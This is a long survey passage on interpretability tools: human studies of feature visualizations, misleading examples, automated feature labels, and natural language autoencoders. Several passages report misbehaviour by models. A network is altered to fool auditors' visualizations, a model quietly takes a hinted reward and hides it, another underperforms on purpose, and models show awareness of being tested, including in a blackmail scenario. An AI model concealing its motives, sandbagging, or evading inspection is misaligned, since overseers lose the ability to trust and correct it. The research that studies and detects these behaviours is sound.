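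Real examples contain no artifacts from an optimiser, but features in photographs often occur together. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit responds to. An optimiser can draw eyes alone if they are enough to raise the activation. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gave separating causes from mere correlates as their main reason for synthesising images, although they also recommended checking the results against real examples.

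### What people learn from each

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well synthetic and natural images help people predict what activates a GoogLeNet channel. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate the channel and nine that activate it least, either all synthetic or all natural. They then chose which of two new photographs, taken from opposite extremes of the channel's range, activates it strongly. The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with natural ones, where chance was 50%. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with natural images.

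Borowski and colleagues had intended the natural images only as a baseline, but their advantage persisted in several variations. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay participants, and both groups did better with natural images. Participants did only slightly better on channels that the 2017 article had singled out as easy to interpret than on random ones.

One objection is that natural reference images have an advantage when the test images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people want explanations of how networks behave on natural inputs. That reply is fair for a user who wants to predict responses to photographs, but it doesn't settle whether synthetic images isolate causes better.

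In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) addressed that question with 323 crowd workers and two of the authors as participants. They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch over a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel responds to a dog's eyes should pick the copy in which the eyes are visible.

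The table gives the accuracy of participants in both studies, by type of reference image.

| Task and reference images | People | Natural | Synthetic | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs; nine strongest and nine weakest shown (2020) | 10 | 92% | 82% | near 50% |
| The same, second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% | – |
| Two photographs; one strongest shown | 23 | 73% | about 65% | – |
| Two patched copies; nine strongest shown (2021) | 50 per condition | 66–67% | 67–68% | 60% |

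On the patch task, synthetic images had no significant advantage over natural ones, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Always choosing the copy whose main object is uncovered, without considering the unit, scored 63%. The experts did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowd, so lack of effort can't explain the low scores. A square of fixed size may not cover exactly the part that matters, and a finer intervention might reveal a difference. But this experiment doesn't support choosing synthetic images on the grounds that they show causes.

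### Larger models and harder questions

Natural images were more helpful than synthetic ones for all nine models tested with the two-photograph task in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). The advantage is therefore not limited to GoogLeNet, which might be a poor basis for conclusions about current models. The models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. Accuracy with natural images was about 80%. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

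That figure depends heavily on using extreme test photographs. For two of the models, they repeated the task with photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations rather than the top. Accuracy fell sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, so people seem to have learned about a very narrow range of the unit's behaviour. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easier than others at the 99th percentile.

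Some of the 80% may not reflect any understanding of the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongest reference images with ones from the middle of the unit's range, which carry almost no information about it. People should then have scored 50% by chance, but they scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, apparently because they could reject the photograph that looked like the weakest references. Using these scores as baselines reverses the ranking of the two models. ResNet-50 scored higher in 2023, by 83% to 80%, but ViT-B/32 is further above its baseline, by 27 points to 23.

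Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong option. Participants saw a synthetic image of a sparse autoencoder feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps showing where it was active in each photograph. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covers 377 people and six vision transformers, and the chance score for the clicking task is 50.

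A model trained on labelled images scored 86 on the click task, while four newer general-purpose models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. Accuracy on standard benchmarks didn't predict these scores. Features active in small, compact regions were easier to locate, but this correlation is based on only six models. The correct locations came from a heatmap method, but a second method gave broadly the same ranking.

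When an interface shows pictures instead of words, users have to name the feature themselves, and different users choose different names. When several people described the same feature, the median similarity of their descriptions was between 0.43 and 0.52, depending on the model, where identical descriptions would score 1. Their confidence was not much of a guide to the click score either, since people were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest score.

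Researchers have improved the synthetic images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a study of a newer method, MACO, with 174 participants and three networks. Both the visualization method and the network significantly affected how often people picked the right photograph. *VITAL* (2025) compared its own method with MACO and others in a study with 58 participants, and the new method's median similarity scores were more than 0.2 higher. One task asked participants how well a synthetic image matched real photographs that activate the same neuron. A method can do well on this task by producing images that look more like the photographs, but an interface could show the photographs instead.

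### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered GoogLeNet so that its feature visualizations showed whatever they wanted. In their main example, a new unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a donut. The circuit works like this:

1. It takes inputs from the network's existing feather unit and donut unit.
2. A small added classifier detects whether the network's input is a photograph or a feature visualization in progress. It is 99.49% accurate, because a visualization that starts from noise never looks much like a photograph.
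3. For a photograph, the circuit blocks the donut signal and passes on the feather signal.
4. For a visualization, it does the reverse, so the optimiser only ever receives gradients that lead towards donuts.

Applying this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In one version, the visualizations showed the *Mona Lisa*. A second trick works without a classifier. Synthetic images usually activate units far more than photographs do, so the trick adds components that stay inactive below that higher level. This gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

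An auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide should therefore not rely on feature visualizations. Most users don't face such an adversary, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered GoogLeNet. They reasoned that a visualization of the class "cat" should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of the layers, its activations were about as similar to those from cat photographs as activations from photographs of unrelated classes were, and similarity rose only in the last third. They tested visualizations of output classes, so visualizations of channels in the middle of the network, such as one for floppy ears, could be better or worse.

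Geirhos and colleagues argue that a feature visualization shows where a function has its maximum but gives little information about the function elsewhere. They prove that even if a user knows exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, the user can't reliably tell whether a new input's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is because another function can have the same extremes but differ greatly in between. The result holds for neural networks in general, and even for convex functions.

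Feature visualizations can still be useful, even though the proof rules out a guarantee. The people who got 82% right in 2020 learned something from synthetic images, at least about extreme photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always together with other evidence such as real examples. They add that real examples aren't a complete safeguard, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate those too.

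### One neuron, three meanings

Real examples can mislead without any manipulation. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most activate neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model. They found a different pattern in each dataset, and each looked convincing by itself. The top sentences in a set of questions from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

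To find out how common this was, two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences from four datasets without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, though there was no reason to think those directions were meaningful. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents that theme.

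Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours and share a topic, whether or not the direction encodes that topic. The annotators' imagination also contributed. One annotator found patterns in 56% of the sets, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per set.

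Some directions had a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. It did for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

A varied dataset helps in a similar way. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from The Pile, a collection of many kinds of text, and found that each set of top examples came from at least two of those kinds. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. The BERT study used one vector per sentence, so features that a sparse autoencoder finds at single tokens may be less prone to the illusion.

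### Do better examples help?

One remedy for narrow examples is to make them more varied. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generate several synthetic images of a unit at once and add a term to the objective that penalises similarity between them:

−Σ cos(G_a, G_b), summed over all pairs of different images a and b

G_a records which channels tend to be active together in image a, which roughly captures its textures. A single visualization of one early-layer unit had suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes. Some of the varied images had no eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. Real examples supported this, including a spoon with a similar colour and texture. For another unit, the varied images showed cats, foxes and cars, where a single image might have suggested only one of these. But pushing the images to differ can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, such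 as stray eyes.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automatically scores real examples for how clear their common theme is and how many themes they contain, and compares the scores with people's judgements in user studies. An interface could use such scores to warn users that a unit may have several meanings.

A designer can also show examples from the whole range of activations. The sharp fall at the 99th percentile suggests a need for such examples, but the experiment didn't test whether they help, because its reference images came from the extremes at every level of difficulty. To find out, someone would have to repeat the experiment with references from the middle of the range.

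A cut-off has its own problem, which Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe. High activations are rare, so most inputs above a cut-off tend to be only just above it, and a small change to the cut-off can replace many of the examples. Their alternative makes strongly activating images more likely without excluding any:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β·s(x))

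Here p(x) is how likely the image x is to occur naturally, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how strongly the selection favours high activations. In a toy simulation that matched the two methods for average activation, examples selected this way stayed closer to the natural distribution than examples above a cut-off. At the highest setting, the distances were 0.51 and 0.62 respectively. For real networks, a diffusion model (an image generator that turns noise into a picture step by step) produces the samples. The diffusion model is a learned prior, so the 2017 warning still applies, and a user can't be sure which details came from the generator.

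Near misses are inputs that closely resemble the top examples but don't activate the unit. The weakest images in the 2020 experiment improved accuracy, but most looked little like the top examples, and the later control suggests that they helped partly by elimination. The patched photographs of 2021 are much closer to near misses, since the two copies differ only in what is covered. Participants saw them only as test questions, though, so neither study shows how well near misses work as explanations. An interface could easily show a labrador with its ear covered, next to the floppy-ear detector's activation before and after. The user would then see the effect of covering the ear instead of having to guess it from other photographs.

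### A feature page on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is an open-source platform with pages for features from several dozen language models, and its search covers more than 50 million features. The page for a feature, such as the freezer feature in Gemma 2 9B, combines top activations, top logits, activation density and a live test, usually under an automatically written label.

The top activations are text excerpts, with shaded tokens, in which the feature was most active in one dataset. If every excerpt were about kitchen appliances, the user still couldn't tell whether the feature also responds to ice hockey at lower activations, or whether another dataset would have suggested a different theme.

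The dataset can determine whether the excerpts make sense. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe pages for a small OpenAI model trained only on Python code. Existing Python datasets had comments, names and strings containing words that the model had never seen in training, and the top activations were uninterpretable. Neuronpedia replaced or removed those words, and the pages became easier to interpret.

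The same model needed a different layout because its negative activations also carry meaning. One of its neurons is most positive at the keyword "for" and most negative at the function name "sorted". The new pages list the most positive and most negative activations side by side. A page with only the highest activations would have omitted half of what this neuron distinguishes.

The top logits are the next tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses. Liu and Deng computed this kind of list from the weights. Unlike the excerpts, the list doesn't depend on the choice of dataset. It is very informative for the freezer feature, but a feature whose list has no clear theme may still have indirect effects, which the panel leaves out.

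The activation density panel shows how often the feature is active and how its activations are distributed, which helps the user judge how typical the top examples are. If most activations are far weaker than those in the examples, the examples represent only a small part of the feature's activity. The panel contains no text, so it can't show what the weaker activations have in common.

The live test shows where the feature is active in any text the user enters. It is the only one of the four panels that lets the user test near misses. For example, the user could enter "The lake froze overnight" or "The police froze his account" to check whether the feature depends on cold, on appliances or on the word itself. Weightpedia, a related project that Lin and colleagues describe, sets a stricter standard for single weights. It shows examples from different bands of effect size and aims to produce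 a short program that correctly predicts when a weight matters.

The live test covers only the sentences the user thinks of, and it shows when the feature is active but not how it affects the model's output. The user can test that effect with Neuronpedia's separate steering tool, which changes the feature's activation and generates text from the altered model.

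## Describing internal states in words

The label on a feature page condenses dozens of excerpts into a phrase. Readers can take in a phrase at a glance and search for it among millions of features, so interfaces for language models rely heavily on words. A label describes what one unit responds to in general. A verbalizer, a newer tool, is a language model that describes the whole activation at one token. Both kinds of description can be fluent but wrong, and the usual scoring methods miss many of the errors.

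### From named concepts to written labels

Network Dissection, a method from 2017, named units in image classifiers by matching them to a fixed list of concepts. It needs photographs in which people have outlined and named objects, parts, materials and so on. For each unit, the method marks the regions where the unit is most active, then compares them with the outlined regions for each concept:

overlap score = area in both regions ÷ area in at least one of them

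Suppose the floppy-ear detector is active over 50 pixels, the outlined ears cover 70, and the two regions share 40. Together they cover 80 pixels, so the score for "ear" is 40/80, or 0.5. The unit takes the name of the best-scoring concept if that score is high enough. The name is easy to check, but if nobody outlined floppy ears separately, the best available name is "ear".

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI replaced the fixed list of labels with labels written by a language model. The model reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a phrase for what they have in common. To score the phrase, a model uses it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If a neuron responds only to kitchen appliances but its label is "cold things", the model will predict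 high activations at "ice" and "froze", which will lower the score.

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute, so newer scores ask easier questions. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, used three of them:

- For the detection score, a language model reads the label and decides which excerpts in a mixed set activate the feature.
- For the fuzz score, all the excerpts activate the feature, but some have the right tokens marked and others have random ones. The model decides which markings are right.
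- The embedding score needs no judge. It measures how well the similarity in meaning between label and excerpt separates activating excerpts from the rest.

Each score runs from 0 to 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A high detection score with a low fuzz score suggests that the label describes the general topic but not the particular words.

### Labels that score well and explain little

Kim and colleagues applied these scores to 16,384 sparse autoencoder features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models each labelled every feature. Three interpretability researchers then judged whether the labels were adequate and, if not, why. A label might omit a pattern in spelling or context, or the feature might respond to unrelated things, in which case no label could be right. Each researcher made 138 to 168 judgements in about two hours, and a classifier extended these to the remaining features.

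For comparison, an automatic rule sorted the same features by their scores alone. One of the system's developers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, prepared reference answers for the 233 features that the researchers had classified by hand. The rule correctly identified 10% of the features with no coherent pattern and labelled 58% of them as well explained. In their sessions, the researchers correctly identified 67 to 87% of the features with no coherent pattern. They also accepted 55 to 75% of the features that the reference answers counted as well explained, compared with 84% for the rule.

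The rule accepted any feature whose labels had an average score above 0.35. Guessing scores 0.5, so this cut-off was lenient and a stricter one might have done better. The reference answers also reflect one person's reading of the categories. Still, the result fits what Bolukbasi and colleagues found with BERT, where people saw a theme in the top examples of most random directions. A language model that reads such examples could also find a theme that isn't there.

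The experiment is less informative about how many labels are bad. In all three researchers' results, about half of the 16,384 features count as well explained and most of the rest as having no coherent pattern. But these totals come mostly from the classifier, which agreed with the reference much less than the researchers' own judgements did (0.23 to 0.29 against 0.60 to 0.65, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement).

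Some failures don't show up in any score for a single feature. One feature responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. The labels looked accurate until a researcher read the two features side by side.

Reading order may matter too. One of the three researchers read the labels before the excerpts. For one feature, the labels all gave the meaning as "missing". This researcher rejected the labels after finding few matches in the excerpts, but later noticed that phrases like "citation omitted" expressed the same idea. The same person reversed two more decisions in this way, while the two who started with the excerpts showed no such effect. This is a small sample, but a designer could easily put the excerpts first and hide the label until the user has formed a guess.

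### Turning an activation into text and back

A label covers one unit across many inputs, so to understand a single activation a user has to combine the labels of all its active features. A natural language autoencoder skips this step by describing the activation directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It works like this:

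1. The model under study reads some text. The software saves its residual-stream vector h at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through, and scales it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer, which begins as a copy of the same model, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector. The software inserts h, suitably rescaled, where the embedding of one token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, z.
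3. The reconstructor, another copy that keeps only the layers up to the one h came from, reads z. It sees neither h nor the original text, and has to output a vector as close to h as possible.

Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here AR(z) is the reconstructor's output, and E averages over many activations and over the descriptions that the verbalizer writes for them. The distance is hard to interpret by itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained:

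FVE = 1 − L ÷ E‖h − h̄‖²

The vector h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always output h̄ would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. If the average squared distance from the original activations is 0.12 for the reconstructions and 0.40 for h̄, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since each description comes with the vector the reconstructor should produce. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, because gradients can't pass through the text it outputs. It generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from changing too much from its initial version.

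Its starting point matters because the loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a token. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled even as the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model "must be thinking" when each snippet breaks off. Both halves of the autoencoder are then trained on pairs of these summaries and the corresponding activations.

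The warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the evaluated autoencoders. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors. Describing activations is also slow, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each one. Describing every position becomes impractical for transcripts longer than roughly ten thousand tokens, so an interface has to choose which tokens to describe or let the user select them by clicking.

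### What the descriptions are good for

In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model has written the second line, the description mentions a rabbit, and the model then ends the couplet with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same kind of planning in an older model with attribution graphs, which take far more effort to read.

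The descriptions have also helped researchers explain unexpected behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such transcript, the only obvious cue for Russian was the user's mention of vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian well before that point. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply either. This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from very little evidence. The researchers then found the probable cause in the training data, which included prompts translated into English with responses left in the original language.

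In another transcript, a rigged calculation tool returned 492 and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. An attribution graph supported this, as features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model called the tool.

A verbalizer can also label single features if the software gives it a feature's vector in place of an activation. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried this on Neuronpedia and got passable labels for some features, though they call the exercise "super unscientific" and don't know why it works. They also tried scoring existing labels by using the reconstructor to turn each label into a vector and comparing that vector with the feature's own, but the scores were almost always very bad. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's description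 of the feature worked better.

### Which claims to believe

The descriptions contain many false statements, or confabulations. The rabbit description, for instance, quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by having Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus 4.6 verbalizer's descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text the model had read. Accuracy depended on how specific the claim was:

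| Type of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text concerns records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation | 24% |

Even the false claims were usually related to the text. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Such errors are harder to notice because a reader who knows the topic will find them believable.

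When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were true more often than claims that appeared at only one. An interface could therefore describe a run of neighbouring tokens and highlight what the descriptions have in common. Recurring claims can still be false, because neighbouring activations share a lot of information, and a verbalizer that makes an error on one may repeat it on the next.

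To test whether the reconstructor could serve as a lie detector, they also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction got. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) measures how far reconstruction falls when a claim is replaced with a different one. It notes a more basic problem with such checks, which is that reconstruction can depend on a phrase even when its content is false.

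All these accuracy figures concern claims about the input, which users can check by reading it. Users have no text against which to check the claims that make a verbalizer useful, such as that the model is planning a rhyme or doubts a tool's answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important with another method.

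### Editing a description to change the model

One such method uses the reconstructor as a way of intervening on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description at the line break in the couplet and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into vectors, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. They then added this direction to the model's own activation at that one token:

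h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the push relative to the size of the activation. At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Pushing any model towards "mouse" could make it write about mice, whatever it had been planning. A second experiment partly answers this objection. In the prompt, the researchers revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, then asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions at a single token of the prompt so that even numbers brought a penalty, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Using a random direction instead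 had less effect. The edit did not name the intended answer, so the model must have used the changed information to choose a number.

This is good evidence that the reconstructor can translate a change of meaning into a change that affects the model's behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the original description was true, because a direction for "penalty" might influence the model even if the model had never represented the reward as described. The behaviour also varied with small changes to the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

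### Starting from false descriptions

The warm start teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude guesses a model might be thinking. In July 2026, researchers repeated the training on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested how much depends on those guesses. They used Anthropic's released code and a fifth as many documents as the original.

Their first two tests were reassuring. In the first, they gave every guess an extra sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and the verbalizer dropped it within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. In the second, they had Claude write a love of Carthage into its guesses, and the share of descriptions mentioning it fell to 0.6% within 200 steps. Text that is the same, or nearly the same, for every activation takes up space without helping the reconstructor, so training removes it.

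For the third test, they told Claude to make every statement false. Of a text on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. They compared the resulting autoencoder with one that had a normal warm start, and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the claims in the descriptions were true of the text:

| Warm start | FVE before reinforcement learning | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
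|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder trained on false statements eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal one, even though more than 99% of its claims were implausible. Reinforcement learning made its descriptions very slightly truer, but made the normal autoencoder's descriptions considerably less true.

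The paper offers two compatible explanations. The first is that the closing paragraph, which discusses the final word of the text, carries most of the information the reconstructor uses, and Claude nearly always quoted that word correctly even when told to confabulate. An autoencoder trained only on these closing paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67. The second is that the false claims are false in a consistent way. If texts about Latin American crafts reliably lead to claims about Portuguese villages, the reconstructor can learn to treat "Portuguese villages" as a sign of Latin American crafts.

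### Why reconstruction can't vouch for truth

In an extreme case, a verbalizer could write "cat" whenever the activation represents a dog, and "dog" whenever it represents a cat. A reconstructor trained alongside it would learn the swap and recover every activation perfectly, though each description would be wrong. More generally, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a false description can contain this information as well as a true one.

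Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer hides information in its exact choice of words. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and found that the FVE fell only slightly. This makes it unlikely that much information is hidden this way, and shows that the reconstructor relies on the meaning of the text. But the test doesn't show whether that meaning is true, because a systematic falsehood would survive all these changes.

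An interface should therefore not present a high FVE as a measure of confidence in a description. A very low FVE can still help users spot a problem, since a description that gives a very poor reconstruction has probably left out a lot.

It is less clear how far the result with false statements extends. It comes from one small model, a reduced dataset and a warm start that nobody would choose in practice. It proves that an autoencoder can reconstruct well while its descriptions are false, but it doesn't show how often this happens in normal use. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder's claims were more accurate than those of either Qwen autoencoder, although its FVE was lower, at 0.61. The comparison is rough because the texts and judges differed, but it gives no reason to think that better reconstruction means truer descriptions, and some reason to hope that larger models produce better descriptions.

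### Do larger models do better?

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models of up to 70 billion parameters. A language model was given only an autoencoder's description and had to pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates. In a separate step, the same model checked every claim in the description against the original text.

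| Model described | True continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description they take up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

The figure for Qwen nearly matches the July replication's result with a normal warm start. The two larger models did better, but about three quarters of the claims about them still lacked support. Some of these claims may be less bad than they look, because a statement about what the model predicts will come next often has no support in the text so far.

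The descriptions were still clearly informative. In one example, the source text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text was discussing someone's real name, but gave it as "Kristopher Ellis", then "Scott Gellell", then "Tracy Ellzell". A reader could learn something true about the activation from the gist of the description, but not from the specific names.

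Lek and colleagues also trained new autoencoders for three models and followed them over time. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more useful for telling similar texts apart, such as one in which Alice lends Bob a book and one in which Bob lends it to Alice. An index of unsupported claims and writing defects also rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96). Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in Claude models, so whether training makes confabulation worse may depend on the model or on how confabulations are counted.

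Part of the trouble may be that the reconstructor has to make a single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right cancel out, so the best single guess is no better than before and the verbalizer earns no reward. Lek and colleagues built an alternative, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. "Horizontal" now helps because it rules out up and down as explanations for the noisy copy.

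This reward lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, a third open model. The descriptions remained about as useful. Most claims still lacked support, however, and neither the new reward nor the old one checks claims against the text.

### Tests with a known answer

Better evidence comes from cases where researchers know or can influence what the model represents. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and gave the difference to a verbalizer, which named the secret word for most of the models. A verbalizer is unlikely to pick the right word from a whole vocabulary by chance. They also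 found that an autoencoder works without retraining on lightly fine-tuned versions of its model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model they tried.

For more elusive states, researchers can at least change the circumstances and see whether the descriptions change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They described 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any description referred to a test. Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model showed awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven tests. Steering the model's activations towards or away from "this is a test" raised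 or lowered the rate, as expected.

The rates at which descriptions show awareness of being tested are hard to interpret because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample, but they are useful for comparing sets of prompts. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed this awareness less often than the model's written reasoning did. Even at tokens next to the passage where the model wrote that it suspected a test, the descriptions did not include that suspicion. An interface that shows a single description with no sign of awareness would therefore give false reassurance.

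Verbalizers also helped AI agents find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. However, a verbalizer trained on a later layer of the same model did not detect the key concept.

### Asking questions instead

An open-ended description may not mention what the user wants to know. Activation oracles are verbalizers that answer questions about an activation, such as what language a text is in or whether the model suspects it is being tested. They learn from activations paired with questions and known answers. In an example from one dataset, an assistant receives an early instruction to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from later in the conversation and learns to answer questions about what the assistant is doing.

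An interface built on an oracle can offer a search box instead of the long text that free descriptions produce, but it also lets the user's expectations influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple rewording raised or lowered test scores by as much as ten percentage points. One of their tests looked at a model that deliberately answered badly. A user could reasonably ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", but the second question supplies a motive that the oracle only has to confirm.

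Their oracles also gave confident but made-up answers. When asked about a query on bypassing electronic locks, one produced an unrelated story about someone choosing a name because it was memorable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such answers harder to assess than errors in free descriptions, because an oracle can base a plausible answer on the question itself. They had trained the oracles on one narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse.

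Nobody investigating the Russian replies would have known to ask whether the model took an English-speaking user for a Russian, but a free description can suggest this without being asked. If someone had asked, a "yes" would have been weak evidence, since an oracle could guess it from the question. An unprompted mention of Russian, repeated over many tokens, is more convincing. A sensible interface might offer free descriptions for finding a hypothesis and questions for following it up. It could also ask each question in several wordings and show whether the answers agree.

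Both kinds of tool use a language model to produce descriptions, and that model can add information that the activation doesn't contain. On the Dallas prompt, for example, a verbalizer that detects only "Dallas" and "capital" in an activation could add "Texas" from its own training, whether or not the model being studied had represented it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that users can't trace a statement to any particular part of the activation. A sparse autoencoder is a much simpler calculation and is less likely to add information, although the language model that labels its features can still do so.

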